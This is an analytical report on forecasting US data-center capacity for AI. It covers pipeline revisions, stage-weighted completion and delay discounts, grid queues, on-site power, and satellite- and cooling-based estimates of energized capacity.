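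Developers often keep plans quiet, so a tracker may learn of a November filing only in April. It can then date the project to November and raise a quarter it has already published, or date it to April and include old news in the new quarter. Wood Mackenzie's upward revisions suggest that it does the first. Its early report *Gridlock*, which counted 51 GW since January 2023, called that "probably only a sample" of total development. When a tracker dates projects by disclosure, the latest quarter is always the least complete, so the end of the series will tend to look like a slowdown even when there hasn't been one.

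Developers also change the size of projects already on the list. A company might disclose a 300 MW building and a year later present it as the first part of a 1.5 GW campus. The tracker can book the extra 1.2 GW in the current quarter, which makes current additions look larger, or add it to the quarter when the project first appeared, which raises the historical figures. Wood Mackenzie doesn't explain in its public summaries which method it uses.

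Duplicate filings inflate lists of utility requests more than lists of named projects. A developer who hasn't settled on a site can ask several utilities for power and build at only one location. According to Reuters Plus, utilities report more than 1,000 GW of data-center applications, over twice the 434 GW of disclosures that Wood Mackenzie tracks. Duplicates and unannounced real projects could each account for some of the excess, but there is no good public estimate of either. A project list can still count the same campus twice, once under the name of a shell company on a permit and again under the name of the eventual tenant. Merging those entries lowers the total even though no one has canceled a project.

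Gross additions count all capacity that entered the pipeline during a quarter, while net additions subtract the capacity that left. If Wood Mackenzie's quarterly figures are gross, developers could have added 25 GW in late 2025 and abandoned about as much, which would explain why the total stayed flat between October and December. A forecaster who knows only the gross figure would miss the cancellations.

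Changes in the rules for connecting to the grid can bunch announcements. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) lists several such policies, including minimum requirements for how advanced a project must be, financial commitments from applicants, and group studies such as Batch Zero in Texas, in which the grid operator assesses many requests together. Developers have a reason to file just before the deadline for joining a group study, or before a new deposit requirement takes effect. The next quarter then looks weak because its projects were filed early. Connelly reports that uncommitted, longer-term capacity in utilities' own pipelines rose significantly in the first quarter of 2026, mainly in Texas. That would fit a rush to file, although she doesn't attribute the rise to one.

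Bunching moves projects between quarters without changing total capacity, so averaging over several quarters removes most of its effect. Averaging doesn't correct for the late discovery of projects, which keeps adding capacity to past quarters.

### Did the pipeline slow down in early 2026?

Wood Mackenzie supported its claim of a slowdown with evidence beyond one weak quarter. It argued that grid constraints were making developers focus on existing projects. Hertz-Shargel told Munis (2026), in *‘A bend in the trajectory’*, that utilities often lacked the grid or generating capacity to connect such large customers quickly, and that companies were realizing they had to work on existing projects "rather than just endlessly adding new ones". The firm also expected the largest developers to increase their capital spending by $94 billion in 2026, which was 58% of the previous year's increase and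 would be the first slowdown in spending growth since 2023.

The later data support this case in one respect. Even after the revisions, additions fell from more than 60 GW to about 44 GW and then to 36 GW, a drop of at least 40% in two quarters. Signed utility commitments also grew slowly at the start of 2026, from 183 GW to 195 GW. The third quarter of 2025 was very likely a peak up to that point.

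However, the halving that started the debate does not appear in the revised series. The fall from the third to the fourth quarter is now about 26% if the third quarter was 60 GW, and somewhat more if it was higher. Solar Builder's claim that the deceleration had lasted "three consecutive quarters" is also overstated, because a series that peaks in the third quarter of 2025 can have fallen only twice by the first quarter of 2026.

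The 19% decline is also weak evidence, because it compares a figure that Wood Mackenzie had already revised with a newly published one. It is fairer to compare figures at the same stage of revision. The first published figures for the three quarters were 45, 25 and 36 GW, a sharp fall followed by a partial recovery. After one revision each, the third quarter was 49 GW and the fourth about 44 GW, a fall of only 9%. No revised figure for the first quarter of 2026 is public yet.

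The slowdown also looks mild over a longer period. The 36 GW added in early 2026 exceeds both the 31 GW predicted by the straight-line trend from 2024 and the increase of about 32 GW in the published total in the first quarter of 2025. Additions fell from an exceptional quarter to a level that would have been a record a year earlier, and they still expanded the 295 GW pipeline by 12% in three months.

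The spending forecast has been the least accurate. *Q4 2026 Data Center Activity Report* (Hispa, 2026) puts the four largest hyperscalers' combined capital spending plans for 2026 at $720 billion to $740 billion. The forecast increase of $94 billion would produce that total only if the four had spent about $630 billion in 2025, far more than they did. Wood Mackenzie's group of developers may not be the same four companies, and company-wide budgets include spending outside the United States, but neither difference is likely to explain so large a gap.

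Hispa's own project count also points to acceleration. LandGate, the data vendor that published the report, counted 819 new US project announcements from January to October 2026, compared with 764 in all of 2025. The monthly average rose 29%, from 64 to 82. Late discovery can't explain the increase, because LandGate has had longer to find the 2025 projects. But the count weights a 50 MW building the same as a 5 GW campus, so announcements could rise while the gigawatts added fall.

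Other measures of planning have dipped briefly and then recovered. The Dodge Momentum Index, which tracks nonresidential building projects in the planning stage, slipped in June 2026. Phillips (2026) reports in *Data centers lifted July's construction planning momentum* that the index rose again in July, driven by data centers.

Hertz-Shargel's explanation could be right even if the size of the slowdown was wrong. Solar Builder reports that capacity in advanced discussions with utilities rose from 37 GW to 107 GW in the first quarter of 2026, as one would expect if developers were pushing existing projects forward. That would increase AI compute in the near term. For example, a developer who stops announcing campuses for 2031 and works on finishing one for 2027 lowers pipeline additions but raises the compute available in 2027. Capacity under construction also grew strongly in the first half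 of 2026 in both CBRE's and JLL's series, which is consistent with this explanation.

The evidence therefore supports only the claim that additions fell from a peak in the third quarter of 2025. It doesn't establish that they were still falling in early 2026, and it has almost no bearing on how much AI compute came online that year.

### How to handle the next figure

The first step is to save every release on the day it comes out. Wood Mackenzie lists its second-quarter reports for 2025 and 2026 as unavailable, so a forecaster who hasn't kept a copy may have to reconstruct old figures from press coverage, as in the table above. The record should include the publication date, the quarter described, the additions, the total and its exact date, the number of projects, and the wording of the scope, since a change in that wording is often the only public sign that the method has changed.

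The next step is to calculate the change in two ways, because neither comparison is fully like for like. Figures for two quarters in the same report share a method, but one quarter's data is more complete than the other's. The figures first published for each quarter are equally fresh, but their methods may differ. When the two results disagree about the direction, as they do for the first quarter of 2026 (down 19% or up 44%), the direction is unknown.

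Percentages need the same care because their base can change without notice. Wood Mackenzie equated 183 GW of signed utility commitments with 22% of the 2025 US peak load, and Connelly later equated 195 GW with 26% of it. The first figure implies a 2025 peak of about 830 GW and the second about 750 GW. Connelly also describes the 6.4 GW added in Texas as a 14% increase, but it is only 7% of the roughly 90 GW the state would have had before, so the 14% may refer to a smaller base. What a category includes can also change. Wood Mackenzie's *US data center pipeline* (2026) puts "high confidence" commitments at 303 GW, which appears to combine the 195 GW of signed agreements with the 107 GW in advanced discussions. Comparing that total with the earlier 183 GW would show a 66% increase, although signed commitments rose by only 7%.

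Averaging over four quarters removes much of the noise from giant projects and filing deadlines, but the result still depends on which report's totals are used. The March report implies that developers added 148 GW in 2025 (241 minus 93), or 37 GW a quarter, which makes the 36 GW added in early 2026 look ordinary. With the restated year-end total of 295 GW, the 2025 average rises to about 50 GW a quarter, and 36 GW looks weak. Some of that increase may belong to earlier years, but Wood Mackenzie hasn't published the restated total for the end of 2024 that would show how much.

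The forecaster should then recompute the change without the largest projects, choosing the cutoff before looking at the result. Suppose additions fall from 50 GW to 36 GW, and the only projects above 2 GW in either quarter were three 5 GW campuses in the first. Without those campuses, additions rise slightly, from 35 GW to 36 GW. The drop came entirely from three announcements, so it is little evidence of what other developers are doing. This test requires a list of individual projects, which Wood Mackenzie sells to subscribers. Without one, a count of projects such as LandGate's is a rough substitute, because each campus counts once regardless of its size.

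Finally, it is better to wait for at least one revision before drawing a conclusion. The delay is about three months, which matters little for projects that take years to build. One revision may not be enough. Wood Mackenzie first raised its figure for the third quarter of 2025 from 45 GW to 49 GW, and then raised it by at least another 11 GW.

A forecaster who can't wait for revisions should publish a range instead of a single figure. First revisions raised the figure for the third quarter of 2025 by 9% and the figure for the fourth by 78%. Applying those percentages to the 36 GW for the first quarter of 2026 gives a range of 39 to 64 GW, which includes both a further decline from the fourth quarter's 44 GW and a new record. Two revisions are too few for a proper confidence interval, and a future revision could be downward.

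## Discounting for projects that slip or are never built

A pipeline total includes campuses that developers will later cancel, shrink or finish years behind schedule. To estimate how much capacity will be energized by a given date, a forecaster can split the pipeline by stage and discount each stage separately:

expected energized capacity = sum over stages of (capacity × probability of completion × share arriving by the date)

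The last factor applies only to capacity that developers eventually complete. Suppose 20 GW is under construction, developers will finish 90% of it, and 60% of the finished part will open by the end of 2027. These projects then add 10.8 GW (20 × 0.9 × 0.6) to the estimate for 2027 and 18 GW to the long-run estimate. The two discounts need separate evidence because a project due in 2027 that opens three years late and one that is never built both add nothing in 2027, but the late project adds capacity in 2030.

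### Why counting projects flatters the pipeline

In Wood Mackenzie's data for the first quarter of 2026, 53% of projects were past permitting, but Connelly notes that they held only 32% of capacity. A forecaster who applied the 53% to the 331 GW total would count 175 GW as past permitting, when the right figure is 106 GW. Projects still waiting for permits were therefore 2.4 times as large as the rest on average. Reuters Plus later gave higher shares, 67% of projects and 45% of capacity, but the size ratio is almost the same.

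The biggest campuses are often the least advanced. Connelly reports that developers have planned massive sites in Utah, New Mexico and West Virginia, where land is available, but are working on only a small fraction of them. According to BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026), companies that have never built a data center are developing 52 of the 100 largest US projects, and those 52 total 87 GW. Among the projects of experienced developers, the median is 8.7 times as large as anything its developer had delivered before.

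Wood Mackenzie also reports the share of capacity under "active development", which was 43% in the first quarter, or 142 GW. That is 36 GW more than had cleared permitting, so the label covers some fairly early projects. The reported share also changes quickly. CleanTechnica's *Good News* (2026) quotes 33% for the end of 2025, or 80 GW of the 241 GW then on the list, and Reuters Plus later gave 63%. Developers are unlikely to have started serious work on another 62 GW in the first quarter, so some of the rise probably came from Wood Mackenzie restating its total or reclassifying projects. Permitting is a safer test because it depends on public documents.

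### How much gets built

The best historical completion rates come from a study by Federal Reserve Board economists, *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data* (Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues, 2025). It used records from Dodge, a construction data firm, to follow about 1,700 US data-center projects from 2003 to 2025. Developers abandoned 33% of them, nearly all during planning, and the annual rate ranged from about 20% to 45%. Developers rarely abandoned projects once construction had begun, so the completion probability for that stage should be close to 1.

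The implied 67% completion rate is probably too high for today's pipeline. The average project in the sample cost $100 million. The "large" group starts at $250 million, enough for less than 20 MW at the construction costs CBRE reports. Developers abandoned large projects about as often as small ones, but that is weak evidence about how often they will abandon 5 GW campuses.

Brandsaas and colleagues treat a project as abandoned after four years in planning without a construction start, which may also make the rate look better than it is. A 2023 project that broke ground quickly counts as a success, while a stalled project from the same year is left out of the sample because it doesn't yet count as abandoned.

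Counting formal cancellations understates how many projects fail, because most failed projects stall without being canceled. Sergent (2026), in *Mapped*, reports that the data firm Cleanview lists more than 3,000 data centers, of which developers have canceled 45, while about 450 have no completion date. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) tracks campuses above 100 MW proposed worldwide from 2021 to 2024. By January 2026, only 3% had been canceled, but 48% were uncertain, delayed or stalled, and 12% had their first phases running.

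Uptime Institute expects developers to build half of all such proposals and to reach the planned capacity at half of those, so it concludes that 25% of planned power will come into use. That calculation omits the power from campuses that open but fall short of their plans. If those campuses reached half their planned capacity on average, the total would be 37.5%.

In October 2026, a similar estimate of 35% for the United States circulated in the press. EconoTimes' *An Estimate Puts U.S. Data-Center Buildout at 35% of Announced Capacity* (2026) doesn't say who made the estimate. Christian (2026), in *There Are Signs of Serious Trouble in the Data Center Industry*, attributes it to analysts at the equity research firm Bernstein, via the *Financial Times*. Christian describes the 35% as a share of planned facilities, but EconoTimes describes it as a share of capacity, not of the number of facilities.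 The EconoTimes description is probably right because it is more specific.

The only public detail about Bernstein's method is that it drew on thousands of planned facilities. Neither account gives the weights or a date by which the 35% should be running. The estimate is therefore useful as a check on how much of the pipeline developers eventually complete, but not for forecasting what will open in any particular year.

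### How late projects run

For the large projects in Brandsaas and colleagues' sample, the median time from plan to construction start was 9 months, and the median time from start to completion was 18 months. One in ten took more than 37 months to start, and one in ten took more than 35 months to build. If a group of such projects broke ground in January 2027, about half would be complete by mid-2028 and 90% by the end of 2029.

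BloombergNEF's durations are much longer, with total development taking 5.3 years for the four largest hyperscalers and 8.4 years for everyone else. Most of the gap between the two groups arises before construction, which hyperscalers reach in 3 years and others in 5.7. BloombergNEF's figures differ from the Federal Reserve's partly because Dodge may list a project only after its developer has spent years securing land and power. BloombergNEF also looked at much bigger projects. Its figures are the better guide for a newly disclosed campus, and they imply that many of the newest projects will be finished in the 2030s.

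A February study by the research firm Sightline Climate (2026) found that 30–50% of the data-center capacity due in 2026 was unlikely to open by the end of the year. Of at least 16 GW due across about 140 projects, 5 GW was under construction and about 11 GW showed no sign of construction, although building typically takes 12 to 18 months. These figures are global (Axios, *Global AI data center boom hits delays*, 2026), but Latitude Media (2026) reports that most of the 5 GW was in the United States.

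Sightline Climate's 30–50% range is surprisingly low given the rest of its study. If 11 of 16 GW had no construction in February and every build took at least a year, almost 70% would miss the deadline. For the range to hold, 3 to 6 GW of that 11 GW would have to open in time, which would require unusually fast building or construction that the firm hadn't detected.

By April, some news outlets had turned the study into a claim that half of US capacity for 2026 was delayed or canceled. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, traced the claim to a Bloomberg article that used Sightline Climate's US figures of about 12 GW due and 5 GW under construction. They argued that the two largest hyperscalers alone were building more than 5 GW, and that many of the projects counted as late never had a realistic 2026 date. For example,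 the developer of Data City, a 5 GW campus in Texas, promised 300 MW in 2026, but satellite images show no physical progress at the site.

Knuhtsen and colleagues work for SemiAnalysis, which sells a competing forecast, but other data support their point about coverage. Sightline Climate counted nearly 6 GW of completions worldwide in 2025, while JLL counted 9 GW in North America alone.

A full count for 2026 won't be possible until 2027. In the six months to June, SemiAnalysis changed its year-end forecast for North America by about 1% for sites that hyperscalers build for themselves and by less than 5% for rented space. By contrast, Network World's *Almost 40% of data center projects will be late this year* (2026) describes a *Financial Times* study, based partly on satellite images, of projects at least three months behind. The figures from a firm called Currence that Patrizio (2026) cites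 in July, in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, are the same as Sightline Climate's from February, so they do not appear to be new evidence.

Both sides could be right, since they measure delay against different schedules. Many developers are missing the dates they announced, but a forecaster who already assumed later dates has little to revise. According to Latitude Media, 26% of the 110 projects due in 2025 missed their announced dates. A forecaster who replaces announced dates with realistic build times shouldn't also apply a delay rate, because that would count the same delay twice.

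### Utility commitments and grid queues

Agreements between utilities and large customers are a second way to measure the pipeline. Connelly's total of 195 GW is well above the 106 GW of projects past permitting, so a signed agreement doesn't mean a building is close to opening. Some of the agreements may also be with factories or other large customers that aren't data centers.

The firmness of commitments varies greatly by region. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, and ERCOT in Texas together account for 69% of capacity that is committed or under construction. Connelly classes over a third of PJM's utility pipeline as high confidence, but describes 86% of ERCOT's commitments as speculative or in early-stage study. The 86% presumably refers to all the projects Texas utilities report, not only those with signed agreements, since an agreement would normally be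 signed after the study.

Knuhtsen and colleagues reach a similar figure by a different method. In April 2026, ERCOT was assessing requests for more than 410 GW, nearly five times Texas's record peak demand of about 85 GW. Data centers made up over 87% of the requested capacity. SemiAnalysis considers 311 GW of that data-center demand, also about 87%, to be "phantom."

Duplicate requests are part of the reason early requests have a low completion probability. If a developer files for three Texas sites and is certain to build at one of them, the average completion probability of those requests is one in three. Since outsiders rarely know which requests belong together, it is safer to use a low probability for the whole early queue than to remove duplicates by hand.

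Deposits and study rules are meant to discourage weak requests. Texas Senate Bill 6 requires developers to prove that they control the site and to pay a study fee of at least $100,000, and Knuhtsen and colleagues report that speculative filings began to slow after it took effect. The site requirement may deter more of these filings than the fee, which is trivial for a gigawatt campus that costs billions of dollars. BloombergNEF finds the strongest evidence for rules that put more of the applicant's money at risk. Ohio Power's tariff for large customers cut its queue from more than 30 GW to 13 GW.

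After such a rule change, the old discount no longer applies. Suppose developers would build 8 GW of the Ohio projects with or without the change. The completion rate would rise from about 27% of the old queue to 62% of the new one. A forecaster who still applied 27% to the new queue would estimate 3.5 GW instead of 8 GW.

### Power plants at the data center

On-site generation lets a developer start operating without waiting for the utility. According to Patrizio, sites that plan to rely partly or entirely on their own power make up fewer than 10% of announced facilities but nearly half of announced capacity. BloombergNEF estimates that the US grid has never connected more than 10 GW of data-center demand in one year. At that pace, meeting BloombergNEF's base-case forecast would require 48 GW of on-site gas generation by 2035.

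Developers have announced far more than that. Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming — maybe* (2026) reports that Global Energy Monitor, a research group, counted 189 GW of gas capacity planned at US data centers by mid-2026, roughly double the total six months earlier. BloombergNEF counted 124 GW in July but could match only 56% of that capacity to a target date. By November its count was 165 GW, according to EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026). These totals are not forecasts, and they can't be read as data-center capacity because a site without a grid connection usually needs spare generators.

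A campus that runs entirely on its own power doesn't need to file a connection request, and its load won't appear on the grid operator's meters. A site that uses both its own power and the grid may show up in utility data at only part of its size. For example, a 1 GW campus with a 600 MW power plant might ask the utility for 400 MW. If it later moves fully to the grid, the utility will record 600 MW of new demand for computers that have been running for years. Forecasters who start from utility data therefore have to add on-site power, while a forecast built from a list of projects should already include it.

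Projects that generate their own power to avoid the grid queue can still be delayed by permits and pipelines. Oracle and the developer STACK Infrastructure planned to power Project Jupiter, a New Mexico campus, with gas turbines and begin operating in late 2026. State regulators questioned the emissions limits in the permit applications, and Oracle switched to fuel cells in April. The fuel cells still needed a new gas pipeline, which the state refused to let cross its land. In May, federal regulators opened a full review of the route. Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect first power in 2029, although Oracle was still promising customer delivery in the first half of 2027.

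### Equipment, labor and local opposition

Late equipment tends to add months to a project that is already under way. At a New Jersey data center for the cloud company Nebius, the builder planned to deliver the first 50 MW in four months. Late deliveries from suppliers added two months, and installing the cooling and electrical systems took longer still. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the 50 MW took 10 or 11 months. The builder had promised 100 MW by the end of 2025, but about 25 MW was running by then. The project was still fast by industry standards, so most of the delay came from an unrealistic schedule.

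Patrizio also lists a shortage of skilled construction workers among the obstacles, but gives no measure of how much time it costs.

Local opposition has become more common. Ars Technica's *$130 billion in data center projects blocked by protests* (2026) reports that the monitoring project Data Center Watch counted at least 75 projects that opponents blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026, a record. The count combines blocked and delayed projects, so it doesn't provide a cancellation rate. The bank Morgan Stanley considers local decisions a bigger constraint than federal policy, according to Fortune (2026).

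Knuhtsen and colleagues think the near-term effect of opposition is small because opponents mostly stop projects that have no equipment on order and no grid agreement. Maine's legislature, for instance, passed a statewide ban when the state had less than 5 MW planned, and the governor vetoed it. If they are right, opposition should lower the completion probability for early-stage projects and leave the weights for those under construction mostly unchanged. There are exceptions, such as Project Jupiter.

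### A worked example

Wood Mackenzie's first-quarter figures can be split into three groups, assuming that all capacity past permitting also counts as active. The weights in the table are illustrative. With these completion probabilities, about 34% of the pipeline is eventually built, close to Bernstein's estimate. The timing assumes that, of the capacity in the most advanced group that is eventually built, about half is running by the end of 2027, including sites that have opened since 2023.

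| Stage | Capacity | Probability of completion | Arriving by end of 2027 | Arriving by end of 2028 | Arriving by end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Past permitting** | 106 GW | 75% | 50% (39.8 GW) | 70% (55.7 GW) | 95% (75.5 GW) |
| **Active, not past permitting** | 36 GW | 40% | 5% (0.7 GW) | 20% (2.9 GW) | 60% (8.6 GW) |
| **Not active** | 189 GW | 10% | 0% (0 GW) | 5% (0.9 GW) | 20% (3.8 GW) |
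| **Total** | 331 GW | 34% | 40.5 GW | 59.5 GW | 87.9 GW |

These totals are cumulative, so growth during 2028 is the difference between two columns, or 19 GW. They leave out projects announced after March 2026, which should matter little for 2028 but more for 2030.

BloombergNEF's forecast of 118 GW installed by 2030 is a rough check on the example. It leaves about 30 GW for those newer projects and for data centers that opened before 2023. JLL's figures imply that North America had about 30 GW at the end of 2024, including sites opened in the previous two years, so the example is at least plausible.

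Changing the weights moves the 2028 result by very different amounts.

| Assumption changed | Energized by end of 2028 | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 59.5 GW | – |
| **Completion past permitting is 90%** | 70.6 GW | +19% |
| **Completion past permitting is 60%** | 48.3 GW | −19% |
| **Everything arrives a year later** | 40.5 GW | −32% |
| **Completion past permitting is 60%, and everything arrives a year later** | 32.5 GW | −45% |
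| **Completion of inactive projects is 20%** | 60.4 GW | +2% |

The same 331 GW pipeline yields between 33 and 71 GW by the end of 2028, depending on assumptions about delays and cancellations. A one-year slip reduces the 2028 total more than a large rise in cancellations among advanced projects does. Speculative campuses make up more than half of the pipeline, but doubling their odds of being built barely changes the 2028 total, although it adds 19 GW in the long run. Forecasts two or three years ahead therefore benefit more from checking the schedules of permitted projects than from assessing whether speculative campuses will be built.

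The weights also have to change when the pipeline data change. If 45% of Wood Mackenzie's later 434 GW total is past permitting, the same weights give more than 100 GW by 2028 from those projects alone. Builders can't have sped up that much in a few months. Many of the added projects would have only just received their permits, so a smaller share of the permitted group should be built by 2028.

A weighted sum also hides how much depends on a few projects. Brandsaas and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which each planned project survived or failed at random. The results formed two clusters, depending on whether a few giant projects such as Stargate went ahead. Their 90% range for annual investment in mid-2026 was about $240 billion to $450 billion. Real projects also share risks, such as higher interest rates or a shortage of gas turbines, so the true range is probably wider. Giving each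 of the largest campuses its own probability and opening date, and using stage averages only for the rest, at least shows how much the total depends on each large campus.

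## Checking what has been switched on

A forecast of future capacity starts from the capacity already running, which outsiders can estimate from two sources. Epoch AI's Frontier Data Centers database estimates it site by site, mostly from satellite images and permits, and a few large companies announce how many gigawatts they have added. The site estimates are better for measuring AI compute because they cover only AI data centers, measure IT power and give each building an opening date.

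### Finding a site and dating its buildings

Epoch AI finds most sites through company announcements, news reports and other databases. After the *New York Times* reported on Amazon data centers in Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers searched images of Madison County for freshly cleared land and compared the buildings there with a known Amazon data center in Indiana. They find some sites by accident. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a search for part of Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio also turned up Amazon and Microsoft sites.

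Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites are frequent and blurry, but sharp enough to show when builders clear the land and put on roofs. Counting the fans on a cooling unit takes images with pixels of 30 cm or less, which usually cost money. A single recent image can cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars, so analysts buy few. Epoch AI, for example, has five images of Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska.

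Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* page, updated in September 2026, lists three finished buildings.

| Building | Estimated opening | Evidence | Site's IT power afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | April 8, 2024 | Roof finished six months earlier; outside equipment looked complete for five months | 79 MW |
| **2** | November 19, 2024 | Roof finished eight months earlier; cooling towers just completed | 158 MW |
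| **3** | June 30, 2026 | Almost complete in mid-May, with little work left | 237 MW |

None of this evidence shows a building being switched on. Epoch AI recorded that it was confident about Building 2 only in April 2025, five months after the opening date it had assigned. The latest image of Building 3 is from May 2026, so the June 30 opening date assumes that Google finished the remaining work on time. June 30 is the last day of the second quarter, so if the building opened a day later, its 79 MW, a third of the site's capacity, would belong to the third quarter.

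Annual totals are therefore more reliable than quarterly ones, even when the estimate of each building's size is perfect.

### Estimating power from cooling equipment

Nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment outside a building indicates how much power the computers inside can draw. Epoch AI calculates

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

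The analyst first has to identify the type of cooling unit. Cooling towers have a few very large fans, while air-cooled chillers are long boxes with many small ones. At Stargate Abilene, each chiller has 24 fans. Epoch AI then estimates the capacity of one unit from features such as the number of fans, their diameter and the unit's floor area, using relationships it found in the specifications of hundreds of cooling products.

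The cooling overhead is needed because power supplies and lighting also give off heat. Total cooling capacity therefore lies between IT power and facility power, so the overhead should be more than 1 but less than the peak PUE.

At one building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and its model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document allowed a check. It put the towers' capacity at 144,480 gallons of water per minute, and by industry convention every 3 gallons per minute can carry away 4,396 watts of heat:

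144,480 / 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW

The two results differ by less than 1%, but the match confirms only the capacity of the cooling equipment. With Epoch AI's default peak PUE of 1.2 for Google, 210.5 MW of cooling would imply at least 175 MW of IT power. The Omaha page lists 79 MW for each building and doesn't explain the difference. Google may have installed spare towers or may run them well below their rated capacity, or the seven towers may serve more than one building. An analyst who relied only on the fan count would have put the building's IT power at more than twice Epoch AI's final estimate.

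### Checking against permits and company statements

Air-quality permits provide a separate estimate of a site's facility power. If a permit covers 60 diesel generators of 3 MW each, the site has 180 MW of backup power, which may be close to its facility power. An estimate based only on generators can be too low for the largest AI sites.

Permit applications for gas turbines often include blueprints, the address, the owner and the number of planned buildings. But permits describe what a company may install, which can differ from what it has installed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that aerial photographs of xAI's Colossus site in Memphis showed 35 gas turbines in April 2025, when the company had been offered permits for 15.

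Companies occasionally disclose the number of chips at a site. Multiplying that number by the server power per chip, and then by 1.14 for networking and other IT equipment, gives the site's IT power. Epoch AI trusts this method more than counting fans, but rarely has the chip counts it needs.

Stargate Abilene is the best-documented case, partly because its developer, Crusoe, published both power capacity and chip numbers in a 2024 report. Epoch AI had six sources for the site's power, some direct reports and others based on its cooling and chip models. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building, and Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent figure.

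Choosing 190 MW per building instead of 147 MW would have raised the estimate by 29%, and the same error would have affected the whole campus. Epoch AI's figure of 206 MW of IT power for the first two buildings equals 103 MW per building, so its later figure of 824 MW corresponds to eight similar buildings. Eight buildings would have a total facility power of about 1.2 GW at 147 MW each, or 1.5 GW at 190 MW each.

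### How large the errors are

Epoch AI's estimates were nearly perfect in the two cases where it learned the true cooling capacity. In other cases, it compared the model's results with a reference value, such as IT power calculated from the number of chips, and they were between 77% and 118% of that value. This range probably understates the model's error, because Epoch AI adjusted the model using the same reference data after finding larger errors at first. Product specifications suggest that actual cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment.

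Overall, Epoch AI estimates that its figure for a site's IT power will be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For a site listed at 100 MW, that means an 80% chance that the true figure is between about 71 and 140 MW.

The total for many sites should be more accurate than the estimate for any one of them, but how much more depends on whether the errors are related. If they were independent, most would cancel out, and a total for around 100 sites would have an 80% chance of being within about 5% of the truth. But many of the estimates use the same cooling model and default ratios. If typical operators run their chillers harder than the model assumes, for example, every estimate based on chillers will be too low. The error in the total is therefore likely to be well above 5%, though still smaller than for a single site.

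Misidentifying the equipment can cause a far larger error. When Epoch AI first analyzed Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, it applied its model for evaporative cooling towers to what were actually air-cooled condensers and got 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The mistake was noticeable only because the estimate was implausible, and at a smaller building it might have produced a believable number. Dividing estimated power by floor area and comparing the result with similar sites is a simple way to catch such errors.

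Standard Amazon buildings have no obvious outdoor fans, so the cooling model doesn't cover them. Estimates for those sites have to come from permits, chip numbers and company statements.

Opening dates can be wrong too. In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* that five sites would probably pass 1 GW of facility power by July 2026. Its figures from late November 2026 suggest that three had done so: Colossus 2, Amazon's New Carlisle campus and Stargate Abilene. Meta Prometheus, which Epoch AI had expected to pass 1 GW in May, had 676 MW of IT power, or about 950 MW of facility power even at a peak PUE of 1.4. Microsoft's Fayetteville site, apparently now listed as Fairwater Atlanta, was due in March, though Epoch AI had called it borderline. It had 636 MW of IT power.

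### What the Federation of American Scientists found

The Federation of American Scientists' study tested satellite imagery on two sites. It isn't fully independent of Epoch AI, because its author had helped annotate images for Epoch's database.

The clearest result concerns Khazna's 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground, and images from the day before show disturbed earth and the outline of the site. In April 2025, it announced that the steel structures were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the visible metal framework was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but its schedule also slipped. It first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025 and later moved completion of the initial phase to December 2026.

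At the second site, Colossus, the local utility had labeled one substation as 150 MW, and the author inferred that another of similar size could supply about the same. The utility later confirmed that it was building a substation to provide 150 MW more, for a total of 300 MW. The study gives a range of roughly 200 to 500 MW for Epoch AI's calculations from the cooling equipment, which includes the published figure but is too wide to confirm it. For a site like this, the utility's statement that it was already supplying 150 MW in May 2025 is much stronger evidence of energized capacity than any image of the roof.

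Researchers at the Federation of American Scientists concluded that satellite images are better for tracking construction than operation, because a finished building changes little from the outside. Cars in the parking lot show that staff are present, but not that the servers are running. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz had argued in late 2024 that images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or the power they consume. The Federation researchers largely accept this and defend satellite imagery on narrower grounds, as a check on visible construction and a rough guide to capacity.

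Thermal images could show that a data-center building has started operating, since it gives off heat when running, though they probably couldn't show how many megawatts it uses. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones, and the imagery company SatVu launched a satellite in March 2026 that can take such images at a resolution of up to 3.5 meters.

### Why the database total grows

Epoch AI listed 99 sites with 15.7 GW of IT power at the end of November 2026, but some of them are abroad, so the total isn't a US figure. DayOne's Nusajaya site in Malaysia alone had 473 MW in a slightly earlier version of the database.

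Epoch AI estimated on December 3 that the database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Dividing the database's 15.7 GW of IT power by 0.46 suggests a world total of about 34 GW for AI, with a range of 20 to 52 GW. The true figure may be toward the upper end because the 46% is a share of compute, not power. The database mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024, which tend to have older chips that need more power for the same amount of compute.

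The database started in November 2025 with 13 US sites, which held about 15% of the AI compute that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. Coverage has since roughly tripled. Much of the growth in the database therefore comes from sites Epoch AI hadn't previously included. If the world's AI compute had doubled in that time, from 15 million to 30 million H100e, the compute in the database would have risen from about 2.5 million to 13.8 million, or 5.5 times the starting amount.

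For example, if Epoch AI had added Omaha to its database in September 2026, the total would have risen by 237 MW that month, even though 158 MW of that had been running since 2024.

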